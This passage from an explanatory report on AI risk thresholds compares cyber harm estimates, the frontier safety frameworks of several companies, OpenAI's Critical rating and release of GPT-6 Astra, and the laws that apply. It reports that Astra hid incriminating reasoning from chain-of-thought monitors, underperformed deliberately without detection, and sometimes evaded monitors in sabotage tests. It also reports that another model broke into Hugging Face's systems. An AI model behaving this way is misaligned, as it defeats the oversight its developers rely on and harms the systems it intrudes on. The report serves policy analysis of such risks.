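Anterola and colleagues include the two quantities missing from the Berkeley weapons limits. For each type of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, as in the invented example, but they measure harm in dollars. They add up the harm that AI contributes across ten types of cyberattack, from stolen passwords to the disruption of national infrastructure. Their baseline is an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with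 a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more (10%) with a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion if the public can use the model through its developer's servers.

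The result changes with the form of access:

| Access to the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

To bring the harm down to $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, although that law concerns damage from a single incident rather than a yearly total. Auditors could use the 1.5% as a test, so a company that says vetting makes its model safe could have to show how many malicious users get through.

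Apart from the starting estimate of $500 billion, the calculation rests mainly on the paper's own assumptions, including all the reductions for different forms of access. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 simulated attacks, not attacks on real companies. Multiplying the estimated chances of success for each step of such an attack instead gives 8.4%. The calculation sets the defensive benefits of AI at zero, which inflates the total, since a model that finds security flaws can also help people repair them. It also counts only extra attempts, which lowers the total by leaving out the added harm from existing attackers who become more successful.

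Another of their results makes me doubt that the total could serve as a threshold. A model that cannot complete any of the simulated attacks still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year in their calculation, because most of the harm comes from simple, common crimes such as phishing. That is almost fifty times the $1 billion limit. The total therefore does little to distinguish an ordinary model from an exceptionally dangerous one.

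Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a simulated attack rather than on this total. A model would cross the threshold by completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, within a fixed computing budget, often enough that the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but under their statistical method a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

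Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical limit for biological risk, because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare for researchers to measure how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. They could only describe the evidence that a future limit would need, above all expert estimates of how much AI helps with the practical stages that now stop most attackers.

They also propose a limit for AI systems that speed up AI research, because they consider it infeasible to calculate the harm from these systems. A company would cross the limit if its models improved at least five times faster than the past trend over at least three months. Anthropic's models stayed under it between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, improving about 2.7 times faster than trend on an index that combines many benchmark scores. However, the trend is based on only two earlier models, and one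 cannot tell from the index whether AI caused the acceleration.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which the Berkeley centre published in January 2026, proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes and effects by probabilities, to include defences in risk estimates. In its example, how persuasive AI-written messages are and how well email filters work both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. When researchers get a new test result for one part of the network, they can update their estimates for the rest.

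The paper cites evidence that shows why defences matter. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing messages that AI had researched and written, against 12% for ordinary phishing. An AI model also detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If it screened every AI-written message that well, and those it missed were as persuasive as the rest, only about 1.5% of AI-written messages would lead to a click. The paper does not propose a definitive threshold, because researchers still have no standard way to turn test scores into the probabilities that such a network needs.

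## What thresholds have companies set, and what happened when models reached them?

Half of the twelve safety frameworks that Seoul signatories had published by December 2025 left out part of what the companies had promised. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI, for example, have thresholds and conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Nvidia has conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds. Only six of the twenty signatories have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

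*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics are also missing from METR's list.

### How three companies treat cyberattacks

Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and lists the action each one triggers.

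| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Measures | Baseline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: High | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Capability | None in the wording | Stronger security, plus safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Capability | None in the wording | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
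| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm | A world without generative AI | A matching level of security and a list of possible deployment measures |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – | – | Testing continues, but the results trigger no required safeguards |

OpenAI's wording is the easiest to test, because an evaluator can give the model a hardened system (one with strong defences) and see whether it breaks in. The company still has to decide how many systems count as "many". The cyber thresholds don't mention a baseline, but the framework implies one, because OpenAI only tracks dangers that people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021.

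DeepMind's threshold is closer to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues proposed, because it refers to expected harm. But DeepMind doesn't define "severe", and estimates of expected harm are still unreliable. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering DeepMind's threshold.

Anthropic's previous policy, version 2.2, named cyber operations as a possible danger but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category without specifying either, so Claude Mythos Preview had no cyber threshold to cross when it appeared in April 2026. METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version, 3.1. In its 2026 documents, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", in which the overall danger depends on several developers.

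Similarly, some clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. OpenAI's clause requires it to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition still allows a company to lower its standards a long way if its competitor is careless.

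### Limits stated in numbers

xAI comes closest to a numerical limit. According to Stelling and colleagues, its threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It has no equivalent for loss of control over a model.

OpenAI also puts figures on the "severe harm" its framework is meant to prevent, defining it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack on a power grid that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would exceed xAI's figure but fall far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst dangers receive the most attention, and that other safeguards cover smaller harms.

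Neither company says how likely such a harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI's definition does not distinguish between a model that creates a one-in-ten chance of a $5 billion attack and one that creates a one-in-a-million chance. These figures therefore limit only severity, while a risk threshold also depends on likelihood.

xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds. The company removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the limits in the draft. The timing doesn't show that xAI dropped the limits because of Grok 4, but it illustrates the weakness of a threshold that a company can edit after seeing its test results. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had also weakened some of their commitments without a clear justification.

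### Do the frameworks say how much risk is acceptable?

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions. These four areas carry equal weight. Scores range from 0%, when a framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, when it meets the highest standard.

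Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Any company could score 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

Scores were especially low for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. OpenAI scored at least 50% for describing the harm it wants to avoid, but only 10% for combining severity with probability, because it says how large a severe harm is but not what probability of one it would accept. It also lost marks because it doesn't document how it chose its tolerance or whether it consulted anyone outside the company. Meta scored higher mainly because it lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

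The frameworks are no more precise about safeguards. No company set a measurable standard for them, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). No company showed in advance that its planned safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for commitments to halt development if safeguards fall short. On this point, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

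These scores measure what companies have written, so a company could score badly despite strict private limits or well with a lax published one. The rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the rankings, since anyone can check that none of the twelve frameworks states an acceptable probability of harm.

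### What did OpenAI do when Astra reached Critical?

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. It can release a High model once it has adequate safeguards, and it later released others at that level, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A Critical rating also restricts development. OpenAI had described its High safeguards in an appendix to the 2025 framework but had not yet worked out what a Critical standard would involve, so the framework requires it to halt development at that level.

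According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing. Before it was sure, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models that the company intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

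The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI says it then began the two-week pause to secure its training systems. Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI also applied the strictest security requirements, widened its monitoring and delayed Astra further. It is therefore impossible to say how long OpenAI would have waited because of the threshold alone.

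It is also hard to establish whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development "until" it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It could argue that it had already met the condition for continuing, because it introduced stricter controls as soon as it suspected a Critical rating. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a complete Critical standard, including safeguards against misuse.

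On 1 September, after the large training run had restarted, OpenAI gave its fullest public account of what such safeguards must achieve. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI may have had an internal standard earlier, but outsiders cannot tell from its announcements.

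In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But the company was still rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it rated Astra using the 2025 definition.

### How strong was the case for the rating and the release?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical rating. In one test, experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas about how to proceed. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain greater control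 of a hardened operating system.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Since the Critical threshold refers to hardened systems, OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a High rating. It chose Critical instead, which placed a greater burden on the company. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

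The case for releasing Astra depended on its safeguards. In a test with prompts designed to defeat its training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has separate filters that may catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. Four private companies tested Astra with its safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also reserved the most advanced cyber functions for approved users.

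The safeguards against Astra acting on its own were less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. It could deliberately perform badly without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that testers had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. An accident in ordinary use is therefore less likely, but because Astra can evade the monitors, the company depends more heavily on the model's good behaviour.

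OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group. They had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient. When OpenAI published the framework, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case supports part of that criticism. The threshold made OpenAI slow down and spend money, but a reader of the framework still can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% was high enough or whether 80% would also have passed.

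OpenAI continued to use the Critical level after Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, includes evaluations for it.

Anthropic's policy had no comparable cyber threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented misaligned behaviour. Those guardrails may work well, but without a threshold, nobody could say in advance which test result would oblige Anthropic to strengthen them or stop.

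### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 4.1 of the code, which METR reproduces, signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", and companies may add risk estimates. The code thus makes capability thresholds the legal norm in Europe, but each company decides where to set them.

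The code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for cyberattacks. OpenAI would therefore need a further tier, either in that framework or in another document, to meet this requirement.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Like New York's RAISE Act and the European code, the law sets no maximum level of risk.

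SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This can discourage companies from making precise promises, because breaking a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% would be much easier to penalise than breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

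Some companies have also written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main policy at the time. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. If regulators enforce only the legal document, OpenAI's rule about halting development at Critical will be binding only if that document repeats it.
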